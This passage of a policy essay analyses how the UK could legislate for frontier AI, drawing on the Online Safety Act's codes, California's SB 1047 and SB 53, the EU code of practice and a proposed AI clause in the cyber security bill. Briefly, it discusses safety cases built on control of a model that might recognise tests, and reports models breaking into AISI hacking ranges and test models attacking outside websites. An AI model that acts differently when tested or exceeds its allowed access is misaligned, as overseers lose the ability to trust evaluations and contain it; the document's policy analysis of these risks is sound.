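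*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, also points out that the lack of an agreed set of safeguards for each level of risk makes it harder for courts to determine liability. The proposal would have US government agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on the levels used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. That would make the duty much clearer, provided the agencies knew which safeguards would work.

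The Online Safety Act has already dealt with one safeguard that did not exist. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Section 121 of the Act lets Ofcom require a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. On an encrypted service, the most likely method is software on the user's phone that checks each image before it is encrypted. Apple announced a version of this in 2021 and abandoned it in 2022, after security researchers warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

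WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave the UK rather than weaken their encryption. In September 2023, shortly before the Bill became law, a minister told the Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where it was technically feasible and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The power to issue notices stayed in the Bill, and more than a year after Royal Assent, Ofcom was still consulting on what those standards should be.

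Children's charities had reason to want Ofcom to have the power to require scanning of encrypted messages, because encryption hides a great deal of abuse. The Act also lets Ofcom order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology, so a company cannot wait for someone else to invent it. Privacy campaigners reply that it may be impossible to build a scanner that finds abuse without subjecting everyone else's messages to the same kind of search, and that Parliament should not have legislated on the assumption that one would appear.

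An AI law could use the same two mechanisms, accrediting safeguards that work and ordering the development of ones that do not yet exist. But drafters would need to decide what happens until the missing safeguards exist. Under section 121, messaging services carry on as before until there is technology to accredit. If an AI law followed that pattern, a developer could release a dangerous model as long as nobody knew how to make it safe. For the most severe harms, the law should instead require the developer to withhold the model.

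### Safety cases, insurance and precaution

Other dangerous industries have found ways to regulate risks that outsiders struggle to measure. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. The operator has to convince the regulator before starting work, so the burden of proof is on the operator.

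*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make that its model is safe. The developer could show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If the model is capable of causing one, the developer could show that its controls would prevent it, or that the model would behave safely even without them. The fourth argument relies on the judgement of another AI system that people have good reason to trust. The first argument is the easiest to check, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. The later ones depend on evidence about how a model behaves, which is less convincing if the model can recognise a test.

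A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the plane was safe, and missed the faults that destroyed it. An AI regulator would need enough expertise to reject a bad safety case, and ministers would have to support the regulator when a rejection delayed a popular product.

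Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk. Britain already requires operators of nuclear sites to have cover for accidents, and makes them liable, up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault. An insurer covering the £10 billion disaster would have to estimate its probability, and would lose money if the estimate was too low. It could also offer a lower premium in return for better safeguards. But insurers have no better records of AI accidents than anyone else, and in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. No private insurer could pay for a disaster that affected whole countries.

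For the gravest harms, Parliament could set a limit that does not depend on the cost of safeguards. Health and Safety Executive guidance from 2001 treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. A similar limit for AI would still require an estimate of the risk, but the developer would have to provide and defend it. A developer that could not show the risk was below the limit could not proceed.

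The most cautious policy is to prohibit some kinds of AI altogether. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government rejected the proposal. Under a ban, courts would not have to consider arguments about costs, but they would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent. A ban would also give up any benefits those systems might bring. That matters to the government, which wants its AI laws to "balance growth and safety", as a minister told MPs (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A duty of care lets a company continue development as long as it can show that it has the risk under control. People who think no company can show that for superintelligence will see little difference between a strict duty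 and a ban.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California came close to enacting a duty of care for frontier developers. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required them to take "reasonable care" to implement safeguards against a model causing or "materially enabling" critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of comparable severity. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

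The bill had provisions for most of the difficulties with the duty. Some obligations began before training, so a company could not avoid them by keeping a model in-house. Information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count towards critical harm. Developers had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. A company that spent more than $10 million on substantially retraining someone else's model could become responsible for the result.

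To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. These factors would have helped a judge identify a careless company, but less so if every developer's precautions were inadequate.

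Wiener had weakened the bill to win support. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and companies feared this meant they would have to prove the model was safe. In August 2024, after Anthropic proposed changes, legislators changed this to "reasonable care" and restricted the state attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

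Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not argue in his veto message that courts would be unable to apply a standard of reasonable care.

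Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, Senate Bill 53, which relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and must follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

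SB 53 is much easier to enforce than a duty of care. The attorney general can compare what a company promised with what it did, without calculating the probability of a disaster. But the law does not require the promises to be adequate, so a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied. The penalties may encourage cautious lawyers to advise developers to promise less.

Disclosure and a duty of care would work better together. Published frameworks and incident reports would give a court evidence of what careful developers do, and the duty would stop a company from meeting its obligations with a poor framework. A government could introduce disclosure first and add the duty after a few years of reports, but a catastrophe might happen before the duty applies.

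### The Commons committee's duty to prevent harm

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on 13 October 2026. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published its first report, which lists "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm" among five approaches that "may be necessary". The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, warned that each has limitations if ministers pursue it alone.

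A literal duty to prevent harm would go further than SB 1047, which required only reasonable care and covered only critical harms. No developer of a general-purpose model could comply, because people will always find ways to use such a model for things like scam emails. Courts would have to read limits into the duty, and companies would not know those limits until judges had decided some cases. The think tank Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposed statutory duties to achieve "doing no harm", which raise the same difficulty, and sensibly recommended consulting on the definition and testing it first. Parliament could keep the committee's aim and set the limits itself, by requiring developers to prevent specified severe harms so far as is reasonably practicable.

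The committee also identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. A duty to prevent harm would fill only some of them:

| Gap identified by the committee | Would the duty fill it? |
|---|---|
| Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | No, the duty depends on these definitions |
| No statutory powers for access to models | No |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly, because developers might hire outside testers to show that they had taken care |
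| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Yes, if the duty applies before release |
| No safety evidence before release | Partly, if the developer bears the burden of proof |
| No mandatory incident reporting | No |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Yes, if the duty covers the decision to publish weights |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Only if victims can sue for a breach |
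| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

Most of the remaining gaps are in a regulator's information and powers. Unless they were filled, the regulator would often learn of a breach only after the harm had happened. AISI, unlike Ofcom, cannot order a company to hand over information. If Parliament had time for only a short bill, it would do better to start with access to models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection than with a duty of care if nobody could check whether companies were complying.

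On 30 November the Prime Minister told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts, possibly working inside the AI companies, should be able to check whether they are managing the risks. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A developer should not be able to decide what the people judging its conduct may see, although some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of its defences could help an attacker. GovAI research published in September found that assessors placed inside AI companies could examine in more depth the risks that depend on internal systems and practices.

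Such access would also make it fairer to put the burden of proof on developers. A company that had shown its evidence to competent assessors, and acted on their advice, would have a good defence if something went wrong. For less serious harms, the law could still require the regulator to prove that the company had been careless. For a disaster that might kill thousands of people, the company that chose to build and run the model should have to show beforehand why doing so was safe enough.

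## Dividing the rules between the statute and the regulator's codes

Before a developer can show that a model is safe enough, someone has to decide what evidence is required. Parliament can specify that evidence in an Act, let ministers specify it in regulations, or leave it to a regulator's code of practice. The Online Safety Act relies heavily on codes. Under section 51, most of the main safety duties do not apply until the first code on each duty comes into force, so their start dates depended on Ofcom's drafting timetable.

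### How Ofcom makes a code

Sections 41 to 49 of the Act, in Part 3, set out most of the procedure for making the codes. Ofcom collects evidence about the risks and how companies could reduce them, then drafts a code. It began collecting evidence on illegal content in July 2022, more than a year before the Bill became law. Schedule 4 requires the measures in the draft to be proportionate, technically feasible and detailed enough for companies to understand what they involve.

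Ofcom must consult the Secretary of State and many others about a draft code. They include representatives of companies, users, children and victims; experts on human rights, public health and new technology; and four commissioners, among them the Information Commissioner and the Children's Commissioner. For a code on illegal content, Ofcom must also consult specialists in law enforcement and national security.

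After revising the draft, Ofcom submits it to the Secretary of State, who must normally lay it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. Either chamber then has 40 days, not counting longer recesses, to reject the code, but neither can amend it. If neither rejects it, Ofcom issues the code, which takes effect 21 days later.

| Stage | Illegal content codes | Children's codes |
|---|---|---|
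| Consultation opens | 9 November 2023 | 8 May 2024 |
| Consultation closes | 23 February 2024 | 17 July 2024 |
| Ofcom publishes the final draft | 16 December 2024 | 24 April 2025 |
| Ofcom issues the codes | 24 February 2025 | 4 July 2025 |
| Codes take effect | 17 March 2025 | 25 July 2025 |

The illegal content codes took 16 months from consultation to commencement, and the children's codes took more than 14. Most of that time passed between the end of the consultation and the final draft, while Ofcom dealt with the responses. The stages after the final draft took about 13 weeks for both sets of codes. Removing Parliament's right to reject a code would therefore save an AI regulator a couple of months at most.

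The Act gave Ofcom 18 months from Royal Assent to submit the first codes on illegal content and child safety, with one possible extension of up to a year. Ofcom published the children's codes a day before the 18 months ran out, based on the publication date in RPC's *Online Safety Act 2023*.

Before a code reaches Parliament, the Secretary of State can direct Ofcom to change it. Ministers originally wanted a very wide power. According to Carnegie UK Trust's *The role of the state*, the draft Bill let them direct Ofcom so that a code reflected "Government policy", and the 2022 version changed this to "reasons of public policy". Carnegie could not see what practical difference the new wording made. *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill* (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, July 2023) still objected that ministers of any party would intrude on decisions about speech and threaten Ofcom's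 independence.

The final Act gives the minister a narrower power to direct Ofcom to change a code. For most codes, the minister needs exceptional reasons connected with national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government, or must be meeting an international obligation. A direction cannot require Ofcom to include a particular measure. If Ofcom changes a code on one of these grounds, both chambers must vote for it before it takes effect.

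Drafters of an AI law should leave out the foreign relations ground. Most of the leading developers are American, and *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the US from seeing new frontier models. A minister who feared losing access again could direct the regulator to soften a code. Under section 44, the minister could also withhold the direction and the reasons for it if publishing them would damage relations with the US. Parliament would still see what the regulator had changed and have to approve the code, but it might never learn why the changes were made.

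### The safe harbour

Section 49 of the Online Safety Act treats companies that follow Ofcom's code as having met the corresponding duty, a rule lawyers call a safe harbour. This gives companies certainty and saves Ofcom from arguing with each of them about what "proportionate" means.

It also leaves companies with little legal reason to do more than the code recommends. Extra precautions cost money and bring no further legal protection. A company that already does more can cut back to the level of the code and remain compliant. Trying something different is riskier still, so a cautious lawyer will usually recommend following the code. Ofcom may not accept the alternative, and a company that departs from the code must also have particular regard to free expression and privacy.

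The effect is most serious where the code has a gap. When Ofcom assessed the risks of illegal content, it identified livestreaming as a feature that abusers exploit. Its first code had no measures specifically for livestreams, and Ofcom did not propose any until June 2025. In the meantime, a company could write in its risk assessment that livestreaming endangered children, do nothing about it, and keep the safe harbour.

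An AI code would probably have more gaps of this kind, because new dangers can appear with each model. Drafters could limit the safe harbour to the risks the code addresses. A developer that followed the code on cyberattacks would then have a defence if a criminal got past its safeguards, but not if it had released the model after its own tests revealed a different danger.

Companies will object that this takes away the certainty they were promised. The objection is fair for the Online Safety Act, since a volunteer who runs a small forum needs a list of things to do. But frontier developers are few and rich, and they know more about their models than any regulator does, so they can reasonably be expected to act on what they know.

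### What Ofcom put in its codes

Lorna Woods told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that the codes concentrate on what the Act names, perhaps because the regulator was "at sea" without clearer instructions.

Schedule 4 is part of the explanation. Ofcom can describe a takedown process in enough detail for a company to follow, but it would find it much harder to describe in advance, for thousands of different services, how to build a recommendation algorithm that does not harm people. Ofcom also has to defend its codes against companies that can afford to sue. These pressures come from the Act, so they count against the view that Ofcom has badly implemented a good law. But the schedule did not prevent Ofcom from recommending, for example, that companies test major design changes for safety before introducing them.

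Damian Collins told the same hearing that Parliament had not demanded perfection. He disagrees with Ofcom over whether platforms must look for illegal content before anyone reports it, and Schedule 4 partly supports both sides. It restricts Ofcom's power to recommend "proactive technology", such as software that scans uploads, and prevents Ofcom from recommending it for private messages. Parliament would hardly have restricted a measure it never expected companies to take, but the restrictions also suggest that it expected scanning to come through the codes, for particular services, rather than be imposed on everyone.

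The safe harbour gives Ofcom the advantage in this dispute. If the code does not recommend scanning for a certain type of service, a company running one can comply without scanning, even if Collins is right about section 10. The same could happen with AI, so if MPs believe that a developer must always test a model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff start using it, they should put that in the Act. The regulator may not read a general duty that way.

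### The late register of the largest services

Ofcom's consultation on illegal content alone ran to more than 1,500 pages. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that the regulator had hired 450 people for online safety and spent a year and a half producing about nine major codes. He accepted that this looked like inactivity from outside, but said Ofcom could not enforce the law without the codes, because "until you have the code you cannot measure the response against it".

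The extra duties on the largest services have taken longest. Ofcom published its register of those services on 10 July 2026, a year later than planned, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026). That was more than 32 months after Royal Assent.

Even then, few of the duties took effect. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation who has been named and what's coming next* explains that some obligations, such as those on free expression and privacy, applied at once. The tools that let adults filter content, and the rules on fraudulent adverts, have to wait for more codes. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, expects the additional duties in 2027. Ofcom has finished the codes that had an 18-month deadline but is still working on the codes for these duties, which the deadline did not cover.

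The Wikimedia Foundation's court challenge to the Category 1 thresholds caused part of the delay. The foundation lost in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology* (Johnson, 2025). After the judgment, Ofcom arranged for companies to comment on its provisional decisions in early 2026 before it settled the list, according to Mishcon de Reya. Ofcom nevertheless decided that Wikipedia is not currently a Category 1 service, based on what The Signpost called a novel reading of the law.

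British courts can strike down regulations but not an Act of Parliament, so the foundation could not have asked a judge to remove the thresholds if they had been in the Act. Leaving a disputed question to regulations can therefore slow a law down as well as make it less democratic. This matters for AI because the companies with the most to lose can afford years of litigation.

The thresholds also show that Parliament gives up some control over rules it leaves to ministers. In 2023 peers secured a change to the Bill so that ministers could put small but dangerous sites, such as forums that encourage suicide, in the top category. Ministers later made regulations under which a service needs more than seven million UK users to qualify, however dangerous it is. MPs and peers who disagreed could not change the number. They could only try to reject the regulations, and rejection would have further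 delayed the extra duties for the largest platforms.

### Objections to skeleton laws

Committees of the House of Lords have complained about skeleton legislation for years. In 2018 the Constitution Committee found it hard to imagine circumstances in which a skeleton bill would be acceptable. In November 2021 reports from two more committees, *Democracy Denied?* and *Government by Diktat*, argued that power had shifted too far from Parliament to ministers.

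Their main objection is that Parliament cannot properly examine a law whose contents do not yet exist. MPs vote for a power because they trust the current minister or support its stated purpose, but the power passes to every later minister. When the regulations are eventually put to Parliament, MPs are very unlikely to reject them. The House of Commons last rejected secondary legislation in 1979.

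*Democracy Denied?*, by the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, also warned about "disguised legislation", meaning guidance and similar documents that have the effect of law but that Parliament may never examine. Ofcom's codes are better because they go before Parliament. But with a safe harbour attached, they settle what companies must do, and MPs have even less influence over them than over regulations, because a regulator writes them and no minister has to defend each measure in a debate.

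Ministers have good reasons to leave some of the technical detail to the regulator. Few MPs could say which tests show that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and those who could would not agree on how to word the requirement in a statute. Companies and researchers can give a regulator detailed comments, and the regulator can revise its codes without waiting for a gap in the parliamentary timetable. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that regulation needs to become more flexible to keep pace with technology. Putting a lot of technical detail in the statute would make it less flexible.

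The delays in implementing the Online Safety Act weaken the claim that delegation is quick. Slaughter and May found them unsurprising, because Parliament had left Ofcom to work out many of the most complex and controversial questions. Those questions would have taken Parliament time too, but Ofcom worked on them after Royal Assent, when platforms had no duties yet. Ofcom also had less authority than Parliament to settle disputes such as which websites deserve the strictest rules.

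The Lords committees' argument is strong for political choices and weaker for technical methods. But a regulator can make a political choice that looks technical, for example when it decides how confident a tester must be that a model is harmless.

### How long an AI law would take

The government introduced the Online Safety Bill on 17 March 2022, and the first safety duties took effect exactly three years later. On the same timetable, if an AI bill were introduced in spring 2027, developers' first duties would begin in spring 2030. Any duties that had to wait for a register like Ofcom's would begin in 2032 at the earliest. This timetable is generous because it leaves out the years of consultation that came before the Online Safety Bill.

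Models have been improving much faster than that. In April 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to defeat a small, weakly defended network that AISI uses to test hacking ability. On 1 December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult network without help in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders, the developer's safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, models went from defeating AISI's easier network to defeating its hardest within eight months.

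A bill that named the tests of spring 2027 would take three years to come into force, and by then those tests would no longer be informative. Codes would not solve this if the regulator followed Ofcom's procedure, since each of Ofcom's first two sets took well over a year. By the time the regulator had consulted on a response to April's models, December's models would have made that response out of date, and the regulator would still have about half a year of work left.

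Most of the delay is avoidable. Parliament could pass a narrow bill in a year. The regulator could consult on a draft code during that year instead of waiting for Royal Assent, although it might have to redo some work if MPs changed the duty. If the final stages then took 13 weeks, as they did for Ofcom, the first duties would apply in summer 2028. The Act could also bring the duties into force on a fixed date, whether or not the code was ready.

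Ministers can sometimes make urgent changes through regulations that take effect at once but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a few weeks. They relied heavily on this procedure during the pandemic, and Lords committees criticised them for using it when they had time to consult. An AI law could allow something similar for codes, so that a regulator could issue a temporary measure as soon as it discovered a new danger. The Online Safety Act has a fast route only for minor amendments, which can skip both consultation and Parliament if the minister agrees.

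### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act itself requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties can take effect without a code of practice, though one describes how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

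The EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. The duties still began on 2 August, a year after the AI Act came into force, and the law allowed the European Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a ten-week delay in writing a code would have postponed the duties by the same amount.

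This left developers only 23 days between seeing the final code and having to comply with the law. The EU eased the pressure by giving the Commission no power to fine them until August 2026, and by allowing them two more years to comply for models already on the market. A first year with duties but no fines lets a regulator learn which parts of a code work before it punishes anyone for breaking it. The UK could do the same for all but the most serious failures.

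The EU code also gives companies less protection than Ofcom's codes do. A developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies. Only formal European standards, which take years to write, will do that. A developer that refuses to sign has to show in some other way that it meets the duties. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code.

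The safety chapter of the EU's code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The developer must then assess them with state-of-the-art methods, define levels of risk and explain which levels it considers acceptable. Because the chapter does not name particular tests, it does not need rewriting whenever a better test appears. Its weakness is that the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. A British code could use the EU's wording on methods if the Act had already set that limit.

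### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

British ministers have begun to regulate frontier AI by a quicker and less open route, amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect the computer systems of essential services such as energy. On 12 October 2026, four days after Breese reported that the AI minister saw no need for an AI bill, the minister promised to amend this one. According to Muncaster, the changes would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and ensure that serious AI incidents could be properly reviewed. Ministers tabled the amendment a week later, Telecompaper reported.

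The clause covers more than incident reports. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. The link to cyber security is the supply chain. If an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the law could treat the developer as a critical supplier, even if the company built its system on a model with freely downloadable weights.

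These powers would give the state a right to examine models and make incident reports compulsory, filling two of the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified. But the clause leaves the detailed rules to later secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident. Parliament could reasonably have expected to see those definitions before it agreed to the powers.

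The rest of the Bill is also a framework. Part 3 lets ministers bring in new sectors, make new security regulations, and issue a code of practice and a statement of priorities, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a duty to consult before making codes and regulations under the Bill, according to a list of amendments to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Another of his amendments, which followed a recommendation from the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, would have removed a power to alter part of the Act by regulation.

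MPs had little opportunity to examine the AI clause. They debated the Bill's remaining stages on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and the Lords version is dated 17 June. Ministers proposed the clause four months later, at the last stage where peers can easily make substantial changes. Writing on 24 October, Smith expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. The clause was still a proposed amendment and needed the agreement of the Lords and then of the Commons, where MPs usually deal with all the Lords' changes to a bill in a few hours.

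A backbench proposal for the same Bill had the same weakness. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an emergency. The text, published by the campaign group ControlAI in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, relied on regulations to create that power. Sobel was working within an existing Bill, but MPs would have been voting for a shutdown power before they knew the rules for using it.

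Smith worries that the clause will make developers slower to release their models in the UK, which has no general-purpose models of its own. In June MPs had voted by 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy on its reliance on foreign technology. Cyber defenders need the best models too. One of OpenAI's tools had just helped to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind perhaps 70% of websites. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK has no AI statute, so its delays must have other causes. The figure is four percentage points higher in the EU, which has a full AI Act. That suggests that a statute does real but fairly small harm, unless the delayed models are the ones that defenders need most.

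The government can argue that the hacking incidents of 2026 made a quick clause better than a thorough bill in 2030. That is a good argument for the powers to test models and demand reports, because without them nobody in government can be sure what it is dealing with, but a poor one for leaving out definitions that would have filled a page or two. If ministers must take a broad power in a hurry, Parliament should make it expire after two years, so that they have to return with a proper bill or give the power up.

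### What to put where

A drafter can divide an AI law's rules between the statute and the regulator's codes by asking who is competent to decide each rule and how soon it will go out of date.

| Content | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The severe harms the law covers | Statute | Parliament can judge them, and they change slowly |
| The duty, its standard and the burden of proof | Statute | They decide who wins in court |
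| Powers to test models, demand information and halt a release | Statute | A regulator should not have to negotiate for them |
| The duty to report incidents, and what counts as one | Statute | Companies have a reason to prefer a narrow definition |
| Start dates, and deadlines for every code | Statute | Work without a deadline was late under the Online Safety Act |
| Spending and computing thresholds | Regulations | The right figures change within a year or two |
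| The form and timing of incident reports | Regulations | They are binding but may need adjusting |
| Additions to the list of harms | Regulations, with a vote in both chambers | They extend the law, so Parliament should see AISI's advice first |
| Methods of testing for dangerous capabilities | Code | They can go out of date within months |
| Safeguards for each level of danger | Code | They depend on evidence about what works |
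| The contents of a safety case | Code | Regulators and developers will learn by doing it |

Some of these rules could move between the Act and regulations. Ministers might prefer to define an incident in regulations, because nobody foresaw in 2024 that test models would attack outside websites. But a broad definition in the Act, covering any serious loss of control or security whether or not it causes damage, would have included those attacks and left the details for later. The Act could also set the first spending threshold and allow it to be changed by regulation. Companies could not then delay the law by suing over the first figure, as Wikimedia did over Category 1.

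The Act should also set the minimum safeguards. Parliament could require every covered developer, from a fixed date, to test its most capable models for the listed harms before using or releasing them, keep the results, and give them to the regulator. These requirements would be workable without a code, since the leading developers already run such tests. A code would later improve the tests, but a developer could not use the lack of one as an excuse for not testing.

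## Getting the bill through Parliament

The Online Safety Bill started from a strong position, because the Conservatives had won a majority of 80 in 2019 and Labour shared the Bill's aims. It still took 19 months to pass, and ministers had to bargain with several groups. Supporters of a frontier AI law are at an earlier stage, because ministers have not introduced a bill.

### Who wanted what from the Online Safety Bill

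Most of the groups that lobbied on the Bill wanted to change it rather than stop it. Different groups had influence at different stages.

| Stage | Who applied pressure | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Before the White Paper, 2018–19 | Children's charities, the *Daily Telegraph*, Labour | Ministers adopted the duty of care |
| Draft Bill, 2021 | Consumer groups, banks, children's charities, the joint committee | Rules on fraudulent adverts and commercial pornography |
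| Commons, July 2022 | News publishers | The largest platforms must notify a publisher before removing its journalism |
| Commons, November 2022 | Free speech Conservatives | Ministers dropped the "legal but harmful" duties for adults |
| Commons, January 2023 | Conservative backbenchers, the NSPCC, Labour | A promise of criminal liability for senior managers |
| Lords, 2023 | Crossbench and opposition peers, bereaved parents | A purpose clause, stricter age checks, help for coroners |
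| Lords, September 2023 | Messaging companies, privacy groups | A ministerial assurance about scanning encrypted messages |

The NSPCC and other children's charities were the Bill's most dependable supporters, though they kept asking for it to go further. *Digital Safety Debates and Regulatory Environments* reports, for example, that Barnardo's warned that sorting services into categories could create a two-tier system in which children found harmful material on smaller sites. The Act's child protection duties apply to services of every size, but many of its extra duties apply only to the largest.

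Bereaved parents gave the campaign much of its force. In September 2022 a coroner found that material Molly Russell had seen online contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Her family had struggled for years to get social media companies to release records of what she saw. Her father, Ian Russell, and other parents worked with Beeban Kidron to change the Bill, and Ofcom can now obtain such records for a coroner investigating a child's death.

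Women's organisations got involved later and also gained a requirement for Ofcom to publish guidance on protecting women and girls. The University of Essex credits Lorna Woods, who worked with charities including Refuge and the NSPCC, with influencing that requirement.

The free speech Conservatives mostly accepted the child protection duties and concentrated on the rules for adults. Boris Johnson's resignation in July 2022 helped them, because the candidates to replace him needed the votes of MPs and party members who disliked those rules.

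Technology companies said they wanted regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, publicly called for new internet rules in March 2019, nine days before the White Paper came out. But *Digital Safety Debates and Regulatory Environments* found that companies mostly tried to avoid responsibility for preventing harm in the joint committee's hearings. Ministers did let them choose their own age-checking technology, and critics complained that companies would pick whatever suited their businesses.

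Privacy groups won the least. They wanted Parliament to leave private messages out of the Bill, and it refused. They got a requirement for Ofcom to commission an expert report before ordering a service to scan messages, and an assurance that Ofcom would order scanning only where it was technically feasible. WhatsApp's and Signal's threats to leave the UK probably did more to secure that assurance than the privacy campaign did.

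### The revolt over senior managers

The 2021 draft Bill would have let prosecutors charge managers only for failing to answer Ofcom's requests for information, and ministers planned to wait about two years before using even that power. They later cut the wait to two months. The joint committee also wanted them to make a named senior manager liable for repeated failures that put users at risk of serious harm, but ministers declined.

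In January 2023 two Conservative MPs, Miriam Cates and Bill Cash, proposed an amendment under which managers could go to prison for up to two years if their company broke its duties to protect children. Nearly 50 Conservatives supported it, including Priti Patel, a former home secretary, and Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader. The NSPCC campaigned for it and Labour was ready to vote for it. By then the government's working majority had fallen to just under 70, so about 35 rebels voting with a united opposition could have defeated the government.

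The Culture Secretary, Michelle Donelan, made a deal with the rebels the day before the vote. They withdrew their amendment, and she promised to add a government version in the Lords, modelled on a recent Irish law. Under the rebels' text, breaking the duty was itself a crime, whereas the Irish model made it a crime to defy the regulator's order to comply.

The final Act follows the Irish model. Ofcom must first investigate, decide formally that the company has broken a specified child safety duty, and tell it what to do. A company that then fails to comply without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and prosecutors can also charge the managers responsible, who still face a maximum sentence of two years.

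The rebels therefore conceded a lot. A manager can run an unsafe service for a long time before facing any personal risk, as Ofcom's slow investigation into X suggests. There was still a fair argument for the change, since nobody should go to prison for misjudging what a court will consider "proportionate", and critics had warned that managers would delete lawful posts to protect themselves.

An AI bill could use the same kind of offence for a model that is still inside the company, because a regulator can order the developer to keep it there. That offence would come too late once the developer had published the model's weights, so the bill would have to make it a crime to publish them without the regulator's permission.

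### The "safe by design" clause

The government had no majority in the House of Lords, where many of the members most active on the Bill were crossbenchers, who belong to no party. Ministers had good reason to negotiate because they could not rely on party discipline to get the Bill through, and the Lords sets no fixed time limits on debate.

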